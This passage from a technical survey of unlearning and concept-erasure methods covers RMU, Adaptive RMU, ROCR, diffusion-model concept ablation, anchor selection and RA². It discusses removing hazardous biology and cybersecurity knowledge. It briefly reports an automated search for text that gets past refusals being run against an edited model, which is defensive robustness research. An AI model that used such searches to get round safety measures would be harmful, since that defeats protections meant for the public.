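ELM and the Harry Potter method both specify what the edited model should write. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, instead specifies what the hidden activations at one layer should be on hazardous text, without specifying what the model should write. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

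### How RMU works

An RMU edit has six steps:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$, usually an early one, and keep an untouched copy of the model for comparison.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of a hidden activation, and rescale the list to length 1. This gives a unit vector $u$, which stays fixed for the whole edit.
3. Multiply $u$ by a number $c$. The result, $cu$, is the anchor.
4. Run the model on a passage from the forget set and measure how far its activations at layer $\ell$ are from $cu$.
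5. Run the model and the untouched copy on a passage from the retain set and measure how far apart their activations are at layer $\ell$.
6. Adjust the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to shrink both distances, then repeat with new passages for up to 500 steps.

The distance in step 4 is the forget loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_{\text{edited}}(x_t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

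Here $h(x_t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the token $x_t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage. The distance in step 5 is the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_{\text{edited}}(x_t) - h_{\text{original}}(x_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Neither term can fall below zero, so the loss can't decrease without limit as it can under gradient ascent. Both terms use activations at layer $\ell$, so training can skip the layers above it, which saves memory.

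Each layer of the model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token's vector separately. Li and colleagues train only the MLPs because they think these hold the model's knowledge.

The number $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes to the model's activations on harmless text. For Zephyr-7B, $c$ is 6.5 and $\alpha$ is 1,200. An activation at zero would be 6.5 from the anchor and add $6.5^2 \approx 42$ to the forget loss. An activation on harmless text that drifted by only 0.19 would add about as much to the total loss, since $1{,}200 \times 0.19^2 \approx 43$. The edit can therefore move activations on hazardous text a long way only if activations on harmless text hardly move.

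All entries of the random vector $u$ are positive, so two separate draws point in broadly similar directions. With thousands of entries, the cosine between two draws is close to 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

Li and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each model:

| Model | Layer $\ell$ | Scale $c$ | Retain weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
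| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

The scale differs by a factor of 46 between models, so a value that works on one model doesn't help in choosing a value for another.

An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice, much as ELM later did with probabilities. Li and colleagues found in further experiments that CUT worked because it made the activation vectors longer, and that the direction contributed little. RMU keeps the added length but uses a random direction, and it performs no worse. This finding is based on benchmark scores, though, and the direction could still affect what the model writes even if it doesn't change multiple-choice scores.

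### Results

Each cell gives the score before and after the edit, as a percentage except for MT-Bench:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

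RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each model's advantage over guessing, and MMLU scores fell by two points at most. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on chemistry, which was not a target, stayed at 45.8%. RMU also works on ordinary school and university subjects. With forget sets made from textbooks, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on economics, law and physics to 27% or 28%.

If about 16% of the cybersecurity questions are harmless, a perfect edit should produce scores of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B and 28.9% for Yi-34B. The actual scores are almost exactly the same, but this is probably a coincidence. Zephyr-7B dropped from 65% to 45% on MMLU's computer security questions, which are mostly harmless, and from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is no better than guessing. An edit that removes some harmless knowledge and leaves some hazardous knowledge can produce the same score as a perfect edit. Li and colleagues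 attribute the lost precision to using Wikitext as the retain set.

### Why the edited model writes gibberish

The edited model often stops making sense when it writes about the erased subjects. The small drops in the table don't measure this, because MT-Bench has no questions about viruses or exploits. Li and colleagues repeated their automatic search for text that gets past refusals, this time on the edited Yi-34B. After 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, one reply consisted almost entirely of the letter A and the word "more".

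Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation. Suppose the edit has worked, so that every token of a hazardous passage has the activation $cu + \epsilon$ at layer $\ell$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error. Let $g$ stand for all the layers above $\ell$, and $W$ for the final matrix that turns a vector into a score for each possible next token. Because $\epsilon$ is small, a linear approximation gives

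$$\text{scores} \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at the point $cu$. The first term is the same for every hazardous passage, because it doesn't contain the passage. The second is noise. Everything the upper layers receive about the text has to come through the activations at layer $\ell$, so if $\epsilon$ were exactly zero the model would predict the same token at every position, whatever the question. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% on a four-option test, provided the right answers are evenly spread. In free writing it produces repetition, or whatever string of tokens the noise happens to favour.

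To test this, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B all 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and recorded the highest score at each of the first 30 tokens of every answer. After RMU, these scores were lower and varied less, so the edited model's preference for its chosen token had weakened. This fits the explanation, although other kinds of damage could also lower the top scores.

The same reasoning explains why the search failed. The search uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the model closer to answering. If the activations stay near $cu$ whatever tokens the attacker tries, those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. This protects the model against this attack but doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

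Measurements of activation size support this. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing text changed little in size, even though the retain loss had used only Wikitext. Gandikota and colleagues found that this disturbance lasts through all later layers under RMU. Under ELM, a similar disturbance fades by the middle layers.

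The difference probably comes from where each method applies its loss. ELM's loss compares probabilities at the end of the model, so training favours edits that keep the upper layers working. RMU applies its loss at layer $\ell$. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the vector it receives, so an oversized vector stays oversized unless a later layer cancels it. The layers above $\ell$ keep their original weights, which were not trained to handle such an input.

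### Scale and layer

Choosing a larger $c$ lowers WMDP accuracy further and faster, but Dang and colleagues found that it also causes a significant drop in MMLU. With a larger $c$, the activations on hazardous text also line up more closely with $u$, until almost all of them have a cosine near 1. (Dang and colleagues derive this alignment mathematically as well, but they start from the odd premise that unlearning keeps the output of the upper layers close to what it was before. The measurement is better evidence.)

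The right value of $c$ depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues fixed $c$ at 6.5 and repeated the edit on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 but did little at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text have lengths below 6.5 before training, and training lengthens them until they approach the anchor. In the later layers, their lengths start above 6.5 and training leaves them unchanged, so the forget loss never converges.

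The reason may be geometric. The easiest thing for three layers to learn is to add the same vector, $cu$, to every hazardous activation. If an activation has length 2 and is at right angles to $u$, adding $6.5u$ gives a vector whose cosine with $u$ is 0.96, which almost completely obscures the original content. If the activation has length 20, the same addition gives a cosine of only 0.31, and most of the original content remains. To get closer to the anchor, the edit would have to cancel each activation separately, which is much harder because activations differ from token to token.

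Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose as a remedy, replaces the fixed scale with a multiple of the activation's own length in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{edited}}(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert\,u\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of a passage. With $\beta = 5$, the chosen value, the anchor is always five times as long as the activation it replaces. If the two are at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the anchor at any layer. The editor still has to choose $\beta$ by trial and error, but no longer has to search for a new scale at each layer.

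Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by a further 15.6% and cybersecurity accuracy by a further 9.6% compared with RMU, averaged over layers 11 to 31. The gain is less clear at layer 7, where RMU already works. When Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, it scored 28.8% on both subjects and 56.8% on MMLU. Adaptive RMU scored 23.7% on biology, 26.5% on cybersecurity and 55.0% on MMLU, which they call a new state of the art. However, the cybersecurity score is below the 28% expected of a perfect edit, so part of the extra drop is probably lost harmless knowledge, and MMLU fell by another 1.8 points. Adaptive RMU is more useful for making the choice of layer matter less than for erasing more at a layer where RMU already works.

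*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) groups RMU, Adaptive RMU and another variant, Random Steering Vector, under the name "representation misdirection" because all three randomise the activations on the forget set.

### Rank-one Concept Redirection

An editor can also change a model's activations without training it. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) sought a remedy for the Harry Potter edit's failure on most questions formatted differently from its training text. They ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, using passages about famous people. The probability of a correct answer fell by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but only 20% on multiple-choice questions about the same facts.

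All these questions contain the person's name, so Ye and colleagues' method, Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR), edits the model where it processes the name. Earlier research suggests that when a model reads "Stephen King", attention in the early layers gathers information about him at the last token of his name. The MLPs then add his attributes to the vector at that position, and the model uses that vector when it processes later tokens. If an early MLP turned the vector into the one the model normally computes for someone else, called the anchor, the later layers should retrieve facts about the anchor instead. In most of the tests, the anchor is Donald Trump.

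ROCR changes only the MLP's second matrix, $W$. The first matrix, followed by a non-linear function, produces a vector $k$, called the key. $W$ turns the key into an output $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden activation. Let $k$ be the key for the erased concept, $h_f$ the model's hidden activation for it, and $h_a$ the hidden activation for the anchor. Changing the output from $v$ to $v + R$, where $R = h_a - h_f$, would turn $h_f$ into $h_a$.

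The editor needs a matrix $D$ to add to $W$, such that $Dk$ is close to $R$. For a set of protected keys, taken from ordinary text, the change should be zero. Ye and colleagues guarantee this with a projection matrix $P$, which strips from any vector the part that lies along the protected keys, and they require that $D = DP$. It follows that $Dk = DPk = Dq$, where $q = Pk$ is the part of the erased concept's key that the protected keys can't account for. The editor then minimises

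$$\lVert Dq - R\rVert^2 + \lVert D\rVert^2$$

The first term asks for the redirection and the second keeps the edit small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(Dq - R)\,q^\top + D = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\,(I + qq^\top) = R\,q^\top$$

and since $q^\top(I + qq^\top) = (1 + q^\top q)\,q^\top$, the solution is

$$D = \frac{R\,q^\top}{1 + q^\top q}$$

Ye and colleagues give a longer formula that simplifies to this one. The matrix is rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It shifts every output along the same line, $R$, by an amount that depends on how much the incoming key overlaps with $q$. For the erased concept's own key, the shift is $q^\top q/(1 + q^\top q)$ of the full distance, so the redirection is never quite complete. It is weak if the protected keys already account for most of the concept's key.

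### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the erased concept is chess, the anchor is draughts and the only protected concept is cooking. Let the keys be $(1, 3)$ for chess and $(1, 0)$ for cooking, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for chess is then $(2, 3)$, and full redirection would move it to $(4, 2)$. The cooking key lies along the first axis, so $P$ removes the first entry of any vector and $q = (0, 3)$. This makes $q^\top q = 9$, and

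$$D = \frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table adds a third concept, the board game Go, which the editor forgot to protect:

| Concept | Key | Output before | Output after | Share of $R$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (protected) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Chess (erased) | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (3.8, 2.1) | 0.9 |
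| Go (unprotected) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.6, 0.7) | 0.3 |

The edit moves the activation for chess nine-tenths of the way to the one for draughts and doesn't change the one for cooking. It also unintentionally moves the activation for Go a third as far as the one for chess, because Go has some overlap with $q$.

A real key has thousands of components. Ye and colleagues average the erased concept's key over five sentences that contain the name, and estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. With so much text, the protected keys probably leave few if any directions completely unused, so a practical edit would have to treat nearly unused directions as free, which makes the protection approximate. The Wikipedia calculation is needed only once per model. After that, an edit to the MLPs of layers 4, 5 and 6 took 21 seconds, compared with almost eight minutes for gradient ascent.

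### Tests of the redirection

Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, erasing 100 well-known people one at a time. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer, in four formats. The results for Llama 3, in percent, were:

| Question format | Erased person: original | Gradient ascent | ROCR | Unrelated facts: original | Gradient ascent | ROCR |
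|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 46.1 | 26.5 | 13.1 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 39.5 | 31.3 | 80.8 | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
| Spelled letter by letter | 42.5 | 36.3 | 30.3 | 43.6 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

ROCR erased more than gradient ascent in every format and did less damage to unrelated facts. On Mistral, negative preference optimisation, a bounded variant of gradient ascent, scored lower than ROCR on the target facts in two of the four formats. This was partly because it damaged the model's general ability to spell out answers. The probability of spelling out the correct answer for unrelated facts fell from 26.8% to 7.6%.

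ROCR's weakest results are on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues want erasure that holds however a question is asked, but the edited Llama 3 still gives the right letter a probability of 54%, compared with 25% for an even guess. ROCR removed 38% of the model's advantage over guessing in this format, a modest improvement on the 31% removed by gradient ascent.

The edited model's answers are fluent but false. When Ye and colleagues asked for Stephen King's first novel, the model named *The Art of the Deal*. It completed "King of" with "real estate", apparently an invented title adapted from "King of Horror" to fit the new subject. Replacing the anchor with random noise also worked, though slightly less well.

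These tests provide little evidence about hazardous knowledge. Ye and colleagues did not use WMDP or compare ROCR with RMU. The method also assumes that a concept has a name and that, in the early layers, a single vector at the name's last token represents it. Their results for famous people give this some support, since the edit works best in fairly shallow layers. It is weaker in the very first layers, where the model may not yet have assembled the concept, and in deep layers, where much of the recall has already happened.

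Every question printed in the paper contains at least the surname King. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" would produce a different key at a different token, so the edit might not affect it. The facts about King also remain in the weights, although the model can no longer retrieve them in the usual way. Expert virology is even harder to tie to a name. An editor could redirect a long list of terms, one edit at a time, but would need to know in advance how each dangerous question will be phrased.

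## How the choice of anchor changes the result

Ye and colleagues redirected most of the famous people in their study to Donald Trump, but their formula would accept any anchor. Researchers who edit image generators have compared anchors more systematically than anyone working on text, partly because image results are easier to check. A classifier can count how many of thousands of generated pictures still show the erased concept, and how many pictures of other things no longer show what they should.

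### Making "Grumpy Cat" mean "cat"

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture and have the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Erasing a concept means changing the noise the model predicts for prompts that mention it.

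Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted artists to be able to withdraw their work from a generator without anyone having to retrain it. Their method, concept ablation, needs an anchor that is either broader than the erased concept or similar to it. For Grumpy Cat, a real cat whose scowl made it famous online, they used "cat", and for Van Gogh's style they used ordinary paintings. The edited model should draw for the erased concept what the original model draws for the anchor:

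$$\min\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{image}\mid c_a)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\text{edited}}(\text{image}\mid c_e)\big)$$

Here $c_a$ is a prompt containing the anchor and $c_e$ is the same prompt with the erased concept in its place. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a diffusion model, this amounts to matching two predictions of noise:

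$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \Phi(x_t, c_a, t) - \hat\Phi(x_t, c_e, t)\rVert\,\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the original model, $\hat\Phi$ is the edited one, $x_t$ is a picture with noise level $t$, and $w_t$ is a weight for that level. Two copies of the model take up a lot of memory, so in practice the model under training makes both predictions, and the training treats the anchor prediction as fixed. An extra loss on ordinary cat pictures keeps the meaning of "cat" from changing, which might otherwise happen because the word is part of the name "Grumpy Cat".

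To get training data, Kumari and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts containing "cat", generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. An edit took about five minutes. They also tried raising the loss on pictures of the erased concept, the image version of gradient ascent, but this worsened the model's pictures of related concepts.

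An anchor can be worded quite differently from the erased concept and still lead the model to produce the same output. Kumari and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to stop an image generator from reproducing particular pictures it had memorised. They used ChatGPT to write alternative prompts for similar content, to serve as anchors, but many of these still produced the memorised picture. They therefore generated more paraphrases and kept as anchors the ten that reproduced it least often. They added the three that reproduced it most often to the prompts being erased, and filtered out the remaining copies of the picture.

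### Seven anchors for the same concept

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how much the anchor matters. (They call the anchor the "target", and use "anchor" for the leading concept in each of their groups, which is the one they erase.)

They chose 25 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted them into five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a leading concept and four relatives ranked by closeness to it. The English springer, a breed of spaniel, leads the dogs. For each concept $j$, they generated 500 pictures and recorded $G(j)$, the share for which the right label was among a classifier's top five guesses. The damage that erasing concept $e$ does to concept $j$ is then

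$$\Delta(e, j) = G_{\text{original}}(j) - G_{\text{edited}}(j)$$

Bui and colleagues began with an empty prompt as the anchor. Erasing "English springer" reduced its score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other four dogs. Most of the other concepts hardly changed, except for the oboe and the bell cote (a small open structure that holds a church bell), whose scores fell whichever concept was erased. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others, so knowledge that is weak to begin with may be the easiest to damage by accident.

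Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on the 25 objects, apart from the same two weak ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version of the generator, showed the same pattern, except that its weak concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

Bui and colleagues then erased one concept from each group with seven anchors: a synonym, two close relatives, a general term for the group (such as "dog"), two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at erasing. The unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, a close relative that was not a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or the moving van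 for the garbage truck, preserved other concepts best while still erasing the target.

A plausible reason is that closely related concepts share most of their features. To turn an English springer into a Clumber spaniel, the model has to change the coat and the build, but it can keep the features that make a picture look like a spaniel. If the anchor is nothing in particular, the model has to break the link between the prompt and those shared features, which it also needs for drawing other dogs. Bui and colleagues don't report where the general term ranked, so their comparison doesn't show whether "dog", the sort of anchor Kumari and colleagues would have picked, works as well as a specific breed.

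### A rule for choosing the anchor

Picking a close relative by hand is easy for one concept but tedious for hundreds. Bui and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for an anchor during training:

$$\min_{\hat\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\;\max_{a}\Big[\lVert \hat\Phi(e) - \Phi(a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat\Phi(a) - \Phi(a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The redirection gap, $\lVert \hat\Phi(e) - \Phi(a)\rVert^2$, measures how far the edited model's output for the erased concept $e$ is from the original model's output for the anchor $a$. The drift, $\lVert \hat\Phi(a) - \Phi(a)\rVert^2$, measures how much the edit has changed the model's output for the anchor. At each step, the search picks the anchor with the largest sum of the two, and training then adjusts the model to reduce that sum.

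Choosing a large redirection gap rules out synonyms, whose outputs are already close to those of the erased concept. Choosing a large drift favours close relatives, because the damage from an edit falls mostly on them. However, a completely unrelated concept also has a large redirection gap, and a synonym also drifts a lot. The rule therefore finds a close relative only if $\lambda$ strikes the right balance. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the erased concept is the English springer:

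| Candidate anchor | Redirection gap | Drift | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | **2.60** |
| Clumber spaniel | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 2.40 |
| Garbage truck | 0.70 | 0.02 | **0.71** | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the search picks the spaniel, but a smaller value gives the truck and a larger one gives the synonym. Bui and colleagues report that the anchors their search found in practice had the two properties they wanted. Checking every possible anchor at every step would take too long, so AGE learns a weighted mixture of a few concepts instead of choosing a single word.

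### Some concepts depend on the anchor more than others

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one anchor can suit every concept. They erased 100 artists' styles, 100 celebrities and 100 kinds of object, trying seven groups of anchors on each. Erasure worked most reliably for celebrities, while styles and objects more often left traces.

To find out why, they copied the edited model's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, into the original model one at a time and measured how much each layer weakened the erased concept. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the weakening. For styles and objects, the effect was spread over more layers. The same pattern appeared within each category. The broad concept "dog" was spread over more layers than "corgi" and was harder to erase consistently.

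Zhang and colleagues conclude that widely spread concepts are more sensitive to the choice of anchor, but their measure of sensitivity mainly shows how hard a concept is to erase. They measure sensitivity by the average amount of the concept left over and the average rate of failure across the seven groups of anchors. If erasure failed equally badly with all seven, the concept would count as highly sensitive even though the choice of anchor made no difference.

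The results for single objects are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased object after an edit with SPEED, an existing method. The generic anchors were words such as "sky" and "ground", while SELECT's anchors were words for things closely related to the erased object.

| Erased object | Empty prompt | Generic word | SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|
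| Pig | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Corgi | 17.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Cat | 85.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Dog | 97.5 | 74.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean of nine objects | 45.9 | 35.6 | 0.5 |

Any anchor removes the concept of a pig, but using an empty prompt as the anchor leaves the concept of a dog almost intact. Good results with a generic anchor on pigs are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on dogs.

SELECT looks for what Zhang and colleagues call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same category as the erased concept but don't share its defining features. A language model suggests candidates, and two tests narrow them down:

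1. Discard candidates that call up the same associated words as the erased concept. After an edit to remove blood, for instance, a prompt with words like "wound" and "stain" might still produce bloodstains, so an anchor with the same associations is a poor choice.
2. Put each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts in place of the erased concept, and choose the one that leaves the most natural sentences, as judged by a language model's perplexity.

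The runners-up go into the list of concepts that the edit must preserve. The SELECT column therefore combines a better anchor with a better retain set, and the table can't separate their effects. The improvement was almost entirely in erasure, which is odd given Bui and colleagues' findings. A classifier recognised objects closely related to the erased ones in 92.5% of pictures with SELECT, 91.6% with generic words and 91.4% with the empty prompt.

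A smaller experiment does isolate the anchor. Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts with five types of anchor and kept everything else the same. Anchors that overlapped with the erased concept did little damage but erased the least. Unrelated anchors erased more and did the most damage, both to close relatives and to concepts in general. With every type, the damage gathered around the erased concept. To combine the two effects, Zhang and colleagues used the score

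$$\min\left(\frac{S}{\tau}, 1\right)\times(1 - D)$$

where $S$ is the strength of the erasure, $\tau$ the strength they consider sufficient, and $D$ the damage to other concepts. Sibling concepts had the highest average score. Because the score gives no credit for erasure beyond $\tau$, it suits anchors that erase just enough, and the people who designed it also designed SELECT. Still, the ranking agrees with the one from Bui and colleagues' 25 objects.

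The anchor matters less when the erasure method is strong. With SPEED, changing the anchor for celebrities from "a person" to SELECT's choice cut the share of recognisable faces from 24.2% to 12.7%. With MACE, a stronger method, the same change cut the share from 2.5% to 1.6% but lowered the combined score for erasure and preservation from 87.3 to 86.3.

### Anchors chosen by machine

*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the harm done by empty and badly chosen anchors. A generator represents each picture as a long vector, and only a tiny fraction of possible vectors correspond to realistic pictures. The paper treats these realistic vectors as a thin, curved surface. When an edit pushes the model's output in some direction, the part of the push along the surface changes one realistic picture into another, and the part at right angles to the surface leads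 away from realistic pictures.

Suppose the vector has $d$ entries and the surface has $k$ dimensions. Wen and colleagues prove that with an empty or badly chosen anchor, more than $1 - k/d - \delta$ of the push (measured by squared length) is at right angles to the surface, with probability at least $1 - e^{-d\delta^2/8}$, for any $\delta$ from 0 up to 1. Stable Diffusion's vectors have 16,384 entries at its usual picture size. If the surface had 100 dimensions, then with $\delta = 0.05$, more than 94% of the push would be at right angles to it, with probability above 99%.

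The proof assumes that such an anchor pushes the model in an essentially random direction. Its conclusion follows largely from this assumption, because almost any random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to a thin surface. But the difference between a trained model's predictions for "dog" and for an empty prompt is presumably far from random. The theory is therefore more useful as an intuition for the experimental results than as independent support for them.

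AutoAnchor, the method that goes with the theory, has a language model write sentences about the erased concept, blank out the concept and fill in the gaps. It drops synonyms and blends the remaining suggestions into one vector, the anchor. It then adjusts this vector until the generator attends to the same parts of a picture for the anchor as for the erased concept. When Wen and colleagues added AutoAnchor to existing methods, removal improved by 6.3% on average and the drawing of other concepts by 6.65%, measured by a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts.

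Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared machine and human choices of anchor directly in *Differential Vector Erasure*. They steer the image generator Flux while it draws and leave its weights unchanged. At each step they compute the directions in which the model would move for the erased concept and for the anchor, and use the difference to correct the picture if it is heading toward the erased concept. For each of 12 kinds of object, the anchor was the broader category. The share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 88.3% to 3.3%, while the share for other objects fell only to 86.3%.

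Anchors picked by a language model worked about as well as those picked by people, which is encouraging for anyone with many concepts to erase. But the test was fairly easy, because the human choices followed a fixed rule that a language model can apply. The good results with broader categories also suggest that "dog" is a reasonable anchor for a breed of dog, at least for a method that doesn't change the weights.

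### Drawing hazardous text toward harmless text

In language models, RMU's random vector is about as unrelated to the erased concept as an anchor can be. The image experiments suggest that it should harm closely related knowledge, and Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *RA²* that it does. They showed models a WMDP question followed by a harmless MMLU question and scored only the answer to the harmless one. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these harmless questions fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, although its ordinary MMLU score barely changed. In one example, the edited model could say which pigment makes plants green, but when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity", its answer began "This is a saaaa".

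Ling and colleagues propose a method called Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), which gives every token of hazardous text an anchor of its own:

1. Run the model on the retain set, which is Wikitext again, and collect hidden activations at one layer.
2. Store 5,000 of them as possible anchors, each time adding the one farthest from those already in the store, so that they cover as much variety as possible.
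3. For each token of hazardous text, find the three stored activations that are closest to its own in direction.
4. Train the model to bring the token's activation closer to those three, giving more weight to the nearest.
5. At the next layer up, keep the activations on the retain set as they were in the original model.

If $u$ is the activation for a hazardous token and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are its nearest stored activations, step 4 minimises

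$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attract}} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\alpha_j\,\big(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{-(1-\cos(u, r_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{-(1-\cos(u, r_i))/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The layers above then receive something like what they receive from an encyclopedia article, which they can process normally. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

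| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| With RMU | 28.6% | 26.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| With RA² | 29.8% | 29.2% | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2% | 50.7% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| With RMU | 36.3% | 25.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| With RA² | 31.0% | 25.8% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

On Zephyr-7B, RA² erased slightly less than RMU and halved the loss of accuracy on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one. The result for Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, is harder to interpret. RA² scored higher than RMU both in the last column and on MMLU. Putting a WMDP question first lowered accuracy by 16 points with RA² and by about 13 with RMU, so RA² scored higher in the last column because it did less general damage, not because the model was less affected by the preceding hazardous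 question.

The clearest evidence about direction comes from an experiment in which Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the attraction, so that training pushed hazardous activations away from the stored ones:

| Version (Zephyr-7B) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 29.3% | 27.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Repulsion | 29.5% | 26.3% | 57.1% | 24.0% |
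| Attraction, weaker retain loss | 27.3% | 28.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| Attraction, 512 stored activations | 29.7% | 28.0% | 56.6% | 37.7% |

Repulsion does at least as well as attraction on the usual measures, WMDP and MMLU, and does worse only on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one. When Ling and colleagues rotated the direction gradually from attraction to repulsion, WMDP scores fell further and MMLU stayed almost flat, but accuracy near the erased subject dropped sharply. Tuning the direction on WMDP and MMLU alone would therefore lead an editor to choose the wrong direction.

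The benefit depended on more than a good direction. Cutting the weight on the retain loss from 260 to 80 removed most of the benefit, even though the attraction remained. A coarser set of anchors also did worse, which makes sense if the aim is to move each token only a short way.

RA² had a smaller advantage over RMU when the models wrote free-form answers. Ling and colleagues asked harmless questions after a hazardous one and scored each model's answers out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. RA² scored 21.0, RMU 18.1 and the original model 27.9. On a separate benchmark for removing memorised books, RA² was roughly level with a variant of RMU that adds adversarial training. Both retained about the same amount of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and the RMU variant kept slightly more of what it should (56.8 compared with 55.4).

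### Steering toward a concept

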